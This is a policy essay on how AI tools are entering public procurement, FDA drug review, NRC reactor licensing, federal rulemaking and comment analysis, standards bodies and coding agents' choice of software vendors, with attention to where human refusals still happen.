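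The VA's inspector general found a similar problem in June 2026. VA leaders had not designated the department's chatbot, VA GPT, as high-impact, because they likened it to a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called flawed. The review concerned the chatbot's use in medical care, so it supports Timm's broader complaint about labelling but does not settle how to classify procurement tools.

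The third set of rules, a GSA contract clause on AI, is easy to confuse with the others. It governs AI that the government buys. GSA issued it in autumn 2026 as a deviation, a change to its acquisition rules ahead of formal rulemaking, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October, the date that Robles (2026) had reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. GSA's June draft would also have required contractors to disclose generative AI that they used to perform their contracts, but it did not require GSA to disclose its own use of such tools.

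A clause of this kind can still change a product as a condition of sale, as the airbag order did. Proposals to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts would use the same power. AI can also enter an agency through a contract for something else. Timm describes a case in which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) paid a 15 per cent premium for a bid that included using Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The agency defended the premium partly on the grounds that AI was important to its mission. A rival complained that the evaluation criteria had never mentioned AI, but GAO found that the tool was sufficiently related to them. NOAA could have refused Gemini, but it treated the tool as an advantage of the bid without having asked bidders for AI or told them that using it would earn credit.

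### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government has presented the removal of human decision-makers as an advantage, whereas agencies in the American disputes insist that people make the final decision. On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would become minister for public procurement. Decisions about tenders would gradually move out of the ministries, and Rama promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption.

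Diella had launched in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helps people find services and obtain official documents. Only this part of the system has a clear public record of operation. The government did not explain at the time of the announcement what human oversight a procurement system would have, and there is no public record of a tender that Diella decided alone.

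After the appointment, the public bodies that buy goods and services kept the legal power to award contracts. The procurement law in force at the time gave them that power and let bidders appeal to a commission of human members. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. He had announced a system that would decide, but the one the public has seen answers questions, which is a different level on the four-level scale of delegation.

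The case for taking discretion away from officials is still serious. An official who can choose among bids can take a bribe or favour a friend. Software has no friends or relatives to favour, and it can apply the same criteria to every bid and keep a complete log. In *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (2024), the economist Ferenc Szucs found that Hungarian officials with more freedom to choose paid higher prices and picked less productive firms. In a system like that, many refusals protect favoured suppliers, and the public would gain if officials could no longer make those refusals.

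How much a government would gain from letting AI award contracts depends on why it overpays. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti compared what Italian public bodies paid for standard goods such as paper and computers. They attributed 83 per cent of the estimated waste to inefficiency that benefited nobody in charge. An AI tool that compared prices well might reduce this waste, but it could do so by advising officials, without awarding the contracts itself.

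Corruption can also move to an earlier stage. Someone who can no longer choose the winner may write requirements that only one company can meet, or influence the people who configure the software. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors investigating alleged tender-rigging had the head and deputy head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, and an arrest does not prove guilt. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that corruption ends when a machine evaluates the bids, because people still buy, train and maintain the machine.

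Brazil's approach is less drastic. Its federal auditors use a tool called Alice to scan published tenders for signs of irregularities and alert people who can investigate. Alice does not choose suppliers, but its alerts give auditors a chance to intervene before the government spends money on a suspicious purchase. An overworked audit office might otherwise have had no opportunity to refuse it.

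## Safety approvals and permits

A licensing agency can keep a product off the market altogether, while a government buyer can only refuse it for itself. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) permission to build and run a power reactor. Both agencies have brought generative AI into their reviews since 2025, and companies and laboratories have begun testing it for writing the applications that the agencies review.

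### Questions, conditions and refusals

Reviewers first check whether an application is complete enough to examine. The FDA has 60 days to do this for a new drug and can refuse to file an application that lacks essential parts. The NRC calls this step an acceptance review. Reviewers then spend much of their time asking questions. NRC staff send formal requests for additional information and audit the applicant's calculations. A company without a good answer may have to run another test or change its design, so questions can change a product even if no one refuses it. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide by asking such questions. An approval can also carry conditions, such as a warning on the label or a limit on a reactor's power.

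A company that is refused approval can often apply again. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a letter listing the problems, and the company can fix them and resubmit. In January 2022 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied Oklo's application to build a small reactor in Idaho because the company had not supplied enough information about matters such as possible accidents. A denial of this kind depends on a reviewer noticing what the application leaves out. The agency did not find that the reactor was unsafe, and Oklo was free to reapply.

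### Elsa, from assistant to entry point

The FDA launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, on 2 June 2025. The agency said staff would use Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code, and were already using it to help review trial protocols and choose which sites to inspect first. Most of this is summarising, the lowest level of delegation, but choosing inspection targets is screening.

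Eight days later Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, proposed a larger role for AI. Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews* reports that they wanted it to make a "first-pass" review of applications, which can exceed 500,000 pages, and hoped to give some companies a decision within weeks. After a first pass, reviewers would start from the AI's selection of what matters, whereas a reviewer who asks for a summary of side effects has already decided what to look for.

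On 6 May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0, a new version of its AI tool, with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 sources of applications and other data. Staff previously had to gather documents and upload them to Elsa. They can now search the agency's data through Elsa itself, as Athni (2026) explains in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. The FDA had also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. Complaints about Elsa from 2025 may therefore not apply to the tool reviewers use today.

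More than 70 per cent of FDA staff use Elsa, the agency's AI tool, voluntarily, according to internal data cited by the lawyer Marc Wagner in *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress in April 2026 that over 90 per cent of reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). Neither figure measures how often staff use the tools or how much they rely on them. Makary said that reviewers mostly used Elsa as a checklist to see whether an application was complete, as reported in *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

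Makary and Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, both left in May 2026. In July Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official who had worked on AI policy, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now governed AI across the agency (2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Fakhouri did not believe staff used Elsa for final decisions, but said the FDA was still not open enough about how they used it. The agency has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). In November it still had no confirmed commissioner and more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

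### Six minutes, two minutes

The best-known claim about Elsa comes from the video in which Makary launched it. RAPS's *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool 'Elsa' ahead of schedule* (2025) quotes him as saying, "One scientific reviewer told me, what took him two to three days ..." Makary did not name the task. A year later, the title of Wagner's article turned this anecdote into a claim that Elsa could review a whole submission in six minutes.

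Cutting a job from two or three working days (16 to 24 hours) to six minutes would make it 160 to 240 times as fast. But if the reviewer then spent a day checking the result, the job would be only two to three times as fast. Nobody has said whether the six minutes included any checking. The FDA ran a pilot before the launch, but according to King & Spalding's *5 Open Questions About FDA's AI-Assisted Review Plans*, the agency's announcement did not give the number of products reviewed or the criteria for success.

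Makary also said that Elsa had cut the initial screening of an application from 60 days to two minutes. He was comparing a deadline with the time a program takes to run, and staff do not spend all 60 days working on the check. They also have to judge whether the studies are good enough to review, which they cannot tell from a list of missing sections. An applicant would still benefit if the FDA could point out a missing table on the first day instead of the fifty-ninth.

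An AI tool that speeds up reviews is less useful if its output is wrong. In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa, the agency's AI tool, had invented studies and misrepresented research. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). Other employees had found it accurate and helpful (RAPS, 2025). FDA Commissioner Marty Makary acknowledged that Elsa, like any large language model, could make things up, and stressed that using it was optional. There is no known public figure for how often it makes things up.

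### Checking half a million pages

The FDA says that when it uses AI, experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Its officials told a conference in 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but according to Hogan Lovells, they would not rule this out in the future.

The promise to verify all inputs is hard to keep literally. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than eight years of full-time work to read 500,000 pages. Teams divide the reading among specialists, and much of a large application consists of tables and individual patient records that nobody reads from start to finish. Reviewers chose which pages to read closely long before they had Elsa, so the new risk is that the tool will make more of those choices for them.

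A reviewer assessing an implant may need trial results, earlier decisions on similar devices and reports of injuries, which used to be in separate systems. Athni expects that Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, could shorten the work by searching them together. The search might also turn up a warning that a hurried reviewer would have missed, which would strengthen the reviewer's power to refuse. But Athni also warns that an error in retrieving data could now spread through a whole review, and that finding and correcting it might take more time than Elsa had saved.

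The FDA has fewer people to do that checking. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some the next month. Athni adds that reviewers who rarely work with the original evidence may become worse at judging it. This is plausible given the Polish colonoscopy results, but no known test has measured how well FDA reviewers work without Elsa after getting used to it.

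### AI that writes reactor applications

Much of the public evidence on AI in nuclear licensing is about writing applications rather than reviewing them. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test with Everstar, whose tool turned a safety analysis written for the department into part of an NRC licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, which the department said would normally take a team four to six weeks.

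The experiment was narrow. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that the 208 pages were a single chapter about a generic reactor, and that specialists had written both the source documents and detailed instructions for the tool. An expert judged the result typical of a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The tool usefully identified missing information, but it sometimes had trouble telling a safety limit, which a reactor must not exceed, from the reactor's normal operating range. If a reviewer missed that mistake, the licence might allow a reactor to run too close to its limit.

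In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, published by Idaho National Laboratory, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real test facility. The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The tool wrote 10,500, nearly twice as much, and no source document supported that number. It also described boric acid controls and emergency cooling systems that belong to other kinds of reactor. One reviewer objected to a thermal power of 600 megawatts, when the facility can host at most 20.

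These errors came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The team gave the same prompt for one section to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both got the leak rate right. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Microsoft tool scored 2 for factual correctness and the newer models scored 5. Yet GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when readings become dangerous, so a draft can have all its facts right and still omit something that a safety reviewer needs. A comparison of one section cannot give a reliable error rate, and models released since then will have improved on these results.

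The specialists who read the Microsoft tool's chapter estimated that the tool would cut the time needed to write such a document by about half, but the researchers did not time anyone finishing it.

Errors could also pass from one document to the next. Everstar's tool cites its sources, which makes it less likely to invent facts, but it would still cite a wrong leak rate if the source contained one. In October 2026 the NRC made such material easier to reuse by letting applicants rely on analyses and test data from the energy and defence departments' demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) explains that applicants must identify any differences between the two projects and that the NRC will still evaluate safety independently. That evaluation will matter more if AI wrote both the original analysis and the application based on it.

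### AI that reviews them, and the eighteen-month limit

The NRC's own use of AI is at an earlier stage. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) dates the agency's first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, to 2025 and lists acceptance reviews among the uses planned for 2026. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* describes a pilot that uses generative AI in reviewing an application for a uranium enrichment plant. Staff also use Microsoft's Copilot to look for precedents and compare documents. These are support tasks, and neither account indicates that a tool decides whether a design is safe.

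In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). It may well be, but other changes had already made reviews faster. All six completed safety reviews that the NRC lists finished ahead of schedule, several of them before SimplifAI existed. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes savings of up to eight months on construction permits to better management, parallel reviews and changes to an advisory committee's work.

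Deadlines have become tighter too. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, calls for a final decision on a new reactor within 18 months and on an existing reactor's continued operation within 12. Two of the six safety reviews on the NRC's list took 21 and 22 months. The order limits the fees the agency can recover if it runs late, but a missed deadline does not automatically approve a reactor, whereas under the 1938 drug law it did approve a medicine. An NRC reviewer who runs out of time can therefore still refuse, but the deadline may limit how thoroughly the reviewer can investigate.

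*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes that AI agents act as intermediaries between the NRC and applicants, settling exchanges that raise no "blocking" issue. It describes a study of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor reviews, which found that 95 per cent of exchanges were of this kind. Dave's group estimates that with these agents a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for an earlier reactor from the company NuScale.

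Routine questions waste time, and a machine that could find missing references would reduce correspondence. But most of the power to stop or change a reactor comes from the other 5 per cent of questions, and a reviewer may not know which those are until the answers arrive. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 exchanges would raise a blocking issue. An agent that treated five of those as routine and handled everything else correctly would be right 99.5 per cent of the time but would miss a tenth of the serious problems.

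### If applications become cheap to write

Four to six weeks is 20 to 30 working days. If a document that took that long now takes one day, the same applicants could in principle file 20 to 30 times as often. The real increase will be smaller for reactors and drugs, because writing is only part of the work. If writing makes up a share *w* of the work and becomes 25 times as fast, output rises by a factor of

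1 / (1 − *w* + *w*/25).

Output rises by about a quarter when writing is a fifth of the work, nearly doubles when it is half, and reaches about seven times its original level when it is nine tenths. The one-day figure also leaves out the time experts need to correct the draft. Fees discourage speculative filing as well. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a typical application with clinical data, though it waives the fee for some small companies.

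A flood of AI-generated submissions is most likely where writing is nearly all the work, as in petitions, public comments and replies to a reviewer's questions. Wagner reports that AI-generated petitions and comments are already multiplying. Each may take little time to read, but the people who read them may also review applications.

A hypothetical agency has 20,000 staff hours a year to review 20 applications, or 1,000 hours each. If filings double and the agency keeps the same standard, its backlog grows by 20 applications a year. If a deadline forces it to decide all 40, each gets 500 hours. At 25 times the original number, each would get 40 hours. The agency could also turn away weak applications at the start, and an AI completeness check could help protect reviewers' time at that stage. More applications bring in more fees to pay for staff, but specialists take years to train, and the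 FDA already has over 1,000 jobs to fill.

If the agency automates its review too, the shortage of review hours may disappear. The Department of Energy plans an agent that will check AI-written documents against NRC guidance before they are submitted, which should catch many honest mistakes. But if the regulator's own tool works in much the same way, an applicant could keep revising a document until it passed. If a checker had a 5 per cent chance of accepting a flawed document each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in 20 independent attempts would be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). Real attempts would not be independent, and many revisions would fix real flaws, so this figure is only an illustration.

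Companies have begun to write their FDA submissions with AI in mind. Hogan Lovells and Wagner advise them to make submissions "AI-ready" by using consistent terms and linking each conclusion to its data. Human reviewers will welcome these changes, but a wrong number can be repeated consistently throughout a submission, so someone still has to check where it came from.

### Who gains from faster applications

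The present system is a barrier for many applicants, whether or not their product is safe. A small company may run out of money during the years of correspondence with a regulator that a large company can afford. Wagner expects AI to help small drug companies and patient groups prepare better submissions. If a tool halved the cost of writing a reactor application, as the Idaho specialists thought possible for safety documents, more firms could compete with the established ones, and some might have safer designs.

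Finding gaps early helps the regulator as well. A company that learns of a missing accident analysis while still designing a reactor can change the design cheaply. If it learns a year into the review, it has a strong reason to defend its existing design. A tool that listed what was missing might have helped Oklo submit a stronger application in 2020, though no software could have supplied analyses the company had not done.

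Patients would gain most from faster reviews of drugs that work, which could shorten the delay before those drugs become available (the "drug lag"). A reviewer who spends two days assembling an old file has two fewer days to judge evidence.

### Refusals since the tools arrived

No known public data show whether AI has changed how often either agency refuses applications, how many questions its reviewers ask or how many approved products later prove unsafe. The FDA's public claims about Elsa mostly concern use and speed.

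The FDA still refuses drugs. When Makary left, health care investors were complaining that the agency had unpredictably rejected promising treatments, according to Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026). This counts against any claim that Elsa quickly led reviewers to approve drugs without scrutiny. It does not show whether they rejected the right drugs, because investors would complain about sound refusals as well as mistaken ones.

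A simple comparison of refusals before and after Elsa's launch in June 2025 would be hard to interpret, because the FDA lost thousands of employees and changed its leaders in the same period. It also began giving selected companies vouchers for reviews lasting one to two months instead of 10 to 12. eMarketer's *Pharma companies prepare for FDA reset after Makary departure* counted 18 vouchers and seven approvals by May 2026, along with complaints about safety and favouritism. Those reviews could be faster because they receive extra attention, whether or not reviewers use Elsa.

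Evidence about safety will take longer still. Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it, and the first drugs reviewed with Elsa 4.0 have been on sale for a few months at most. The wait will be longer for reactors, since a plant that receives a construction permit in 2026 will take years to build before it has any operating record.

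## Regulations and technical standards

A regulation or technical standard can change every product of a kind at once, whereas a licence covers one company's drug or reactor. A safety rule can require all carmakers to fit a device that most would rather leave out, and a standards committee can decline to add a feature to equipment used around the world. American agencies have begun to use AI to write rules and sort public comments on them.

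### Proposals, comments and reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency that wants to make, change or repeal a binding rule must usually publish a proposal and explain it. Anyone may then comment. The agency has to consider the comments, answer the significant ones and justify its final rule. Ascher (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that comments can number in the hundreds of thousands or millions, and that final rules often run to hundreds of pages. Important drafts also go to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office that can send them back. People harmed by a final rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if it conflicts with a statute or if the agency's action was "arbitrary" or "capricious".

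Commenters cannot veto a rule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that commenting is not a vote, and that one well-supported comment is often more useful than a thousand form letters. But if an agency does not answer a serious objection, the commenter can challenge the rule in court and cite the comment. Commenters therefore depend on judges, whose power to cancel rules is in dispute. Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur* reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a judge cancel a rule for everyone.

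### The airbag option that nobody discussed

The 1983 Supreme Court case over automatic crash protection in cars shows why an agency's reasons matter. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seat belts, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. It expected 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and drivers could have permanently detached most of these belts. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the rule might no longer save enough lives to justify its cost of about $1 billion, and rescinded it.

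State Farm, an insurer, challenged the decision and won. Writing for the Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) pointed out that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, which it still thought effective, but "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed doing so. In court, the car industry offered reasons against an airbags-only rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them. It also held that repealing a safety rule must meet the same test as making one. All nine justices agreed about the airbags, though four thought the agency had said enough about detachable belts.

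The Court sent the matter back without ordering anyone to install airbags. This led to the 1984 rule that phased in automatic protection. By the Justice Department's count, the analysis, rulemaking and litigation had by then taken nearly 15 years.

The missing sentence was good evidence that the agency had not considered the alternative, but it would be weaker evidence today. A language model can write a plausible paragraph dismissing every alternative to a rule, even if no official has thought about any of them, and a court might find nothing missing. But an official who asked a model what the agency had overlooked would probably have heard about airbags in time to consider them. In a later essay, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher suggests that agencies use models in this way, by having them argue against the agencies' proposals.

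### The Transportation Department's twenty-minute draft

The US Department of Transportation, which lost the airbag case, now wants to write rules much faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration in December 2025. The presenter asked them for a topic and typed a few keywords into Gemini, which produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the legally binding part.

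According to people who were there, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing a rule, that staff would catch the errors, and that much of the explanation in such documents was "word salad". At a meeting the following month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and set a goal of 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for White House review. According to notes of the meeting, he said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough".

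Some employees were alarmed by the plan. One called it "wildly irresponsible", and another thought it would reduce the job to proofreading. Transportation rules keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding, and writing them takes knowledge of the technology and of earlier rules and court decisions. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

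Writing rules quickly has real benefits. NHTSA estimated in 1980 that automatic protection in every car would save about 9,000 lives a year, so delay meant preventable deaths. An agency that can write rules quickly can also restrict a dangerous technology sooner. The demonstration is a year old, and current models would probably produce a better draft.

A better draft would still strongly influence the final rule, because it settles which options the public gets to discuss. Courts generally require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so an agency that wants to adopt a very different option may have to publish a new proposal and take comments again. Suppose a model drafts a rule on delivery drones that compares three noise limits but never mentions keeping drones away from homes. Residents can suggest this in their comments, but the agency then has grounds to say it is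 outside the scope of the proposal. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, warns that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." An official who wrote the draft herself might also have left the option out, but she would at least have had to decide what to include.

The plan is now subject to an AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), dated 26 August, which requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results used for a "final DOT action document". On an ordinary reading, that covers a final rule but not the proposal before it, although the policy also calls for human oversight throughout an AI system's life. The policy does not set a minimum review time or limit how many drafts one employee may approve.

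The same policy requires the department to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Employees must first copy any official records into a proper filing system, so what survives depends on what they judge to be a record. A lawsuit over a rule may begin months after someone typed the prompt. Ascher thinks there are reasonable arguments that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads a machine's output, but calls them untested. Courts rarely let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision, so without the prompts, challengers could struggle to prove that officials only proofread the output.

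### Repealing rules by the thousand

DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk led, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked presentation that The Washington Post first reported in July 2025 and ProPublica also described. The AI would draft the documents, and lawyers would edit them.

DOGE associates also developed a tool called SweetREX at the Department of Housing and Urban Development. *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo by Skerry for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the tool was still in development in August 2025, when officials discussed it on a call with the White House budget office. Public Citizen, which opposes the use of AI in rulemaking, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used the tool. The Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork. None of this shows that AI has led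 to the repeal of half of federal regulations, or of any particular rule.

AI has a more direct influence on the agenda when officials use it to choose which rules to repeal than when they use it to draft a repeal they have already decided on. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has recommended AI for identifying outdated or redundant rules and incorrect cross-references. But a rule that no company has broken in twenty years may be obsolete, or it may look redundant because it still deters violations.

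Under *State Farm*, an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule. AI makes such explanations easier to write, but it may do much less to reduce the cost of challenging them in court. Zerzan described the Transportation Department's approach as "flooding the zone". If public interest groups could afford ten lawsuits a year, they could challenge half of 20 repeals but only 5% of 200. Badly reasoned repeals should be easier to defeat, and companies that rely on a rule may also sue to keep it, as State Farm did. Even so, an agency could lose every case and still get most of its repeals through if it repealed enough rules.

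Ascher's later essay proposes that agencies produce AI-written text only as fast as their staff can properly review it. That would protect the staff's time but give up much of the speed that DOGE and the Transportation Department wanted.

### Machines that read the comments

Several agencies use or are testing AI to handle public comments. The EPA says it may use AI to pick out substantive comments, separate the arguments in them, group the arguments by theme and summarise individual comments. People write the responses and still base them on the comments themselves. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral.

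The CDC began its project in July 2023, after proposing a change to its foreign quarantine rules. Its analysts chose generative AI partly because they could reuse it on later rules without training a new model, according to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. But whether a comment supports or opposes a rule is a poor guide to how much it matters. A hospital might welcome a quarantine rule but warn that one clause would make it impossible to transfer patients. It would count as a supporter, even though its warning might be the most important comment the agency receives.

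If officials read only the summaries, the tool that prepares them determines which objections officials see. Its work is difficult to check. If an agency receives 20,000 comments and staff read 500 at random, they have a 2.5 per cent chance of reading any particular one. The sample can show whether the tool is usually accurate, but it will probably miss the one comment that ought to change the rule. Ascher suggests testing tools on past rulemakings that people have already analysed, or checking whether the summaries include comments that staff independently consider significant. Staff are more likely to know about a comment from a large trade association than one from an unknown engineer, so the second check is less likely to reveal that the engineer's comment was left out.

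An omission from a summary of public comments is easier to discover than one in a contract award. Agencies post most comments online, and a commenter can compare them with the points answered in the final rule, whereas a losing bidder may never see the summary that counted against it. But a reply no longer proves that anybody read the comment. A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that an agency using AI could answer more people individually and appear more responsive, possibly without anyone noticing the AI.

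Outsiders have had trouble finding out which agencies use AI to analyse public comments. Student Defense, a legal advocacy group, asked the Education Department in July 2025 for records on whether it did so. The department did not respond, and the group sued.

### Machines that write them

AI can also write the comments that regulators receive. Skerry reports that Southern California's main air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The authority may have had other reasons, so the comments did not necessarily cause the rejection. Whether a comment is genuine depends less on whether AI wrote it than on whether a real person held the opinion and agreed to send it.

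Reading 20,000 comments at three minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one employee. Agencies have long handled mass mailings by grouping identical letters. The EPA, for example, posts one sample of a form letter online with the number of copies. AI can word every copy differently, which makes them harder to group and gives an agency a strong reason to buy its own AI. Legally, 20,000 versions of one argument count for little more than a single version, but they can make other arguments hard to find. They may also impress elected or politically appointed board members, who have reason to care how many people seem to be angry.

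The strongest case for AI in this process is that it could help people who have never had much chance to take part. A trade association can pay lawyers to read a 600-page proposal, but a tenants' group or a small manufacturer probably cannot, and reading it once would take 20 hours at two minutes a page. A chatbot could find the ten pages that affect them, explain the terms and help them turn their experience into the specific, well-supported comment that the EPA asks for. The National Academy of Public Administration made a similar point in 2023, that putting rules into a form computers can search would help people find the parts that concern them.

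AI would give such a group more time and knowledge, two of the conditions for refusal. The group would still have to check the chatbot's account of the proposal, and large companies can use the same tools to write more and better comments. How much small groups gain therefore depends on whether officials still read closely enough to recognise a good comment from an unfamiliar sender. At a technology conference in January 2026, a Transportation Department official predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". If one model wrote the group's objection and another dismissed it, the group would have submitted a comment that no official had considered.

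### Consensus and the wiretapping question

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets technical standards, has one member body per country. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO counts a vote against a draft only if the member gives technical reasons, so a member needs enough expertise to explain its objection.

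The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards, has no formal membership and does not decide by majority vote. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", meaning that the group has considered every serious objection on its merits, though some objectors may remain unhappy. The chair judges when the group has reached that point, and participants can appeal.

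The evidence about AI drafts and comment tools comes from government agencies and does not show how much standards committees rely on AI. The effects may not be the same in those committees, where participants are often engineers who build the products and judges play little part.

The IETF's best-known refusal concerned wiretapping. In 1999 one of its working groups was designing a standard that would let the parts of a distributed telephone switch communicate. Telephone companies had long built wiretapping features into their equipment, often because the law required it, and some participants asked whether the new standard should include them. The IETF had never added such a feature. Its leaders decided that the question was too general for one working group and opened a mailing list, Raven, to discuss it. In a message that October, they asked whether another organisation would do the work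 if the IETF refused, and whether it might be safer for the IETF to do it well.

Nearly 500 people joined the list, and about 50 posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a general meeting in Washington. Some thought governments had no right to wiretap at all, while others thought somebody would build the feature anyway and that the people who had developed the technology should do it. In a show of hands, many opposed adding the feature and few supported it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. WIRED's report on the outcome, quoted in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, describes four months of debate and thousands of messages.

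In RFC 2804, published in May 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) declined to consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards (IETF, 2000). It argued that national laws differed too much for an international body to design around them, and that a hidden way to listen in would make protocols more complex and less secure even when nobody was using it. It also argued that existing network features already allowed plenty of wiretapping when users did not encrypt their messages. The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was morally wrong, because participants disagreed and a protocol cannot detect whether its use is moral. It encouraged companies that built wiretapping systems to publish the designs so that others could find the flaws.

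The participants had months to argue and knew the technology well enough to explain what the feature would do to everyone's security. Their refusal also depended on someone noticing early that an apparently technical request raised a question for the whole organisation. If the working group had treated it as just another requirement, the general debate might never have happened.

Wiretapping equipment spread regardless. In 2004 the network equipment maker Cisco published its own design for lawful interception through the IETF's document series. The IETF's leaders attached a note referring readers to RFC 2804 for why such designs should be left to individual vendors rather than included in a common standard. Governments could still require companies to provide wiretaps, but the IETF had kept the feature out of its shared standards.

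## Product rollout and software agents that choose tools

Companies make most decisions to adopt software privately, so these decisions never reach a regulator, a public buyer or a standards committee. An engineer who wanted a new database would compare a few products and propose one. A security team would then ask where the supplier kept the data and who could read it, and a manager would approve the cost. Any of them could say no, although small firms often skipped the reviews and people working alone had nobody to ask.

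A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, can turn all of this into a single step. Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026) describes a test in which a user with no software background asks Anthropic's Claude Code to make a travel app remember what they type into it. Five minutes later the agent recommends Neon, a company that hosts databases, because it has a free tier and won't pause an app that is rarely used. The user accepts, and the agent installs it. In a second test, a senior engineer asks another agent, Cursor, for a managed database with predictable costs. Cursor also recommends Neon, and the engineer approves.

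Both users could have refused, because the agent named a product and waited for an answer. But a developer who types "add payment processing to this app" may get working code for a particular payment company without being asked first or having compared it with any other. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 59 per cent of respondents used agents at work, up from 31 per cent a year earlier.

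### What the agents pick

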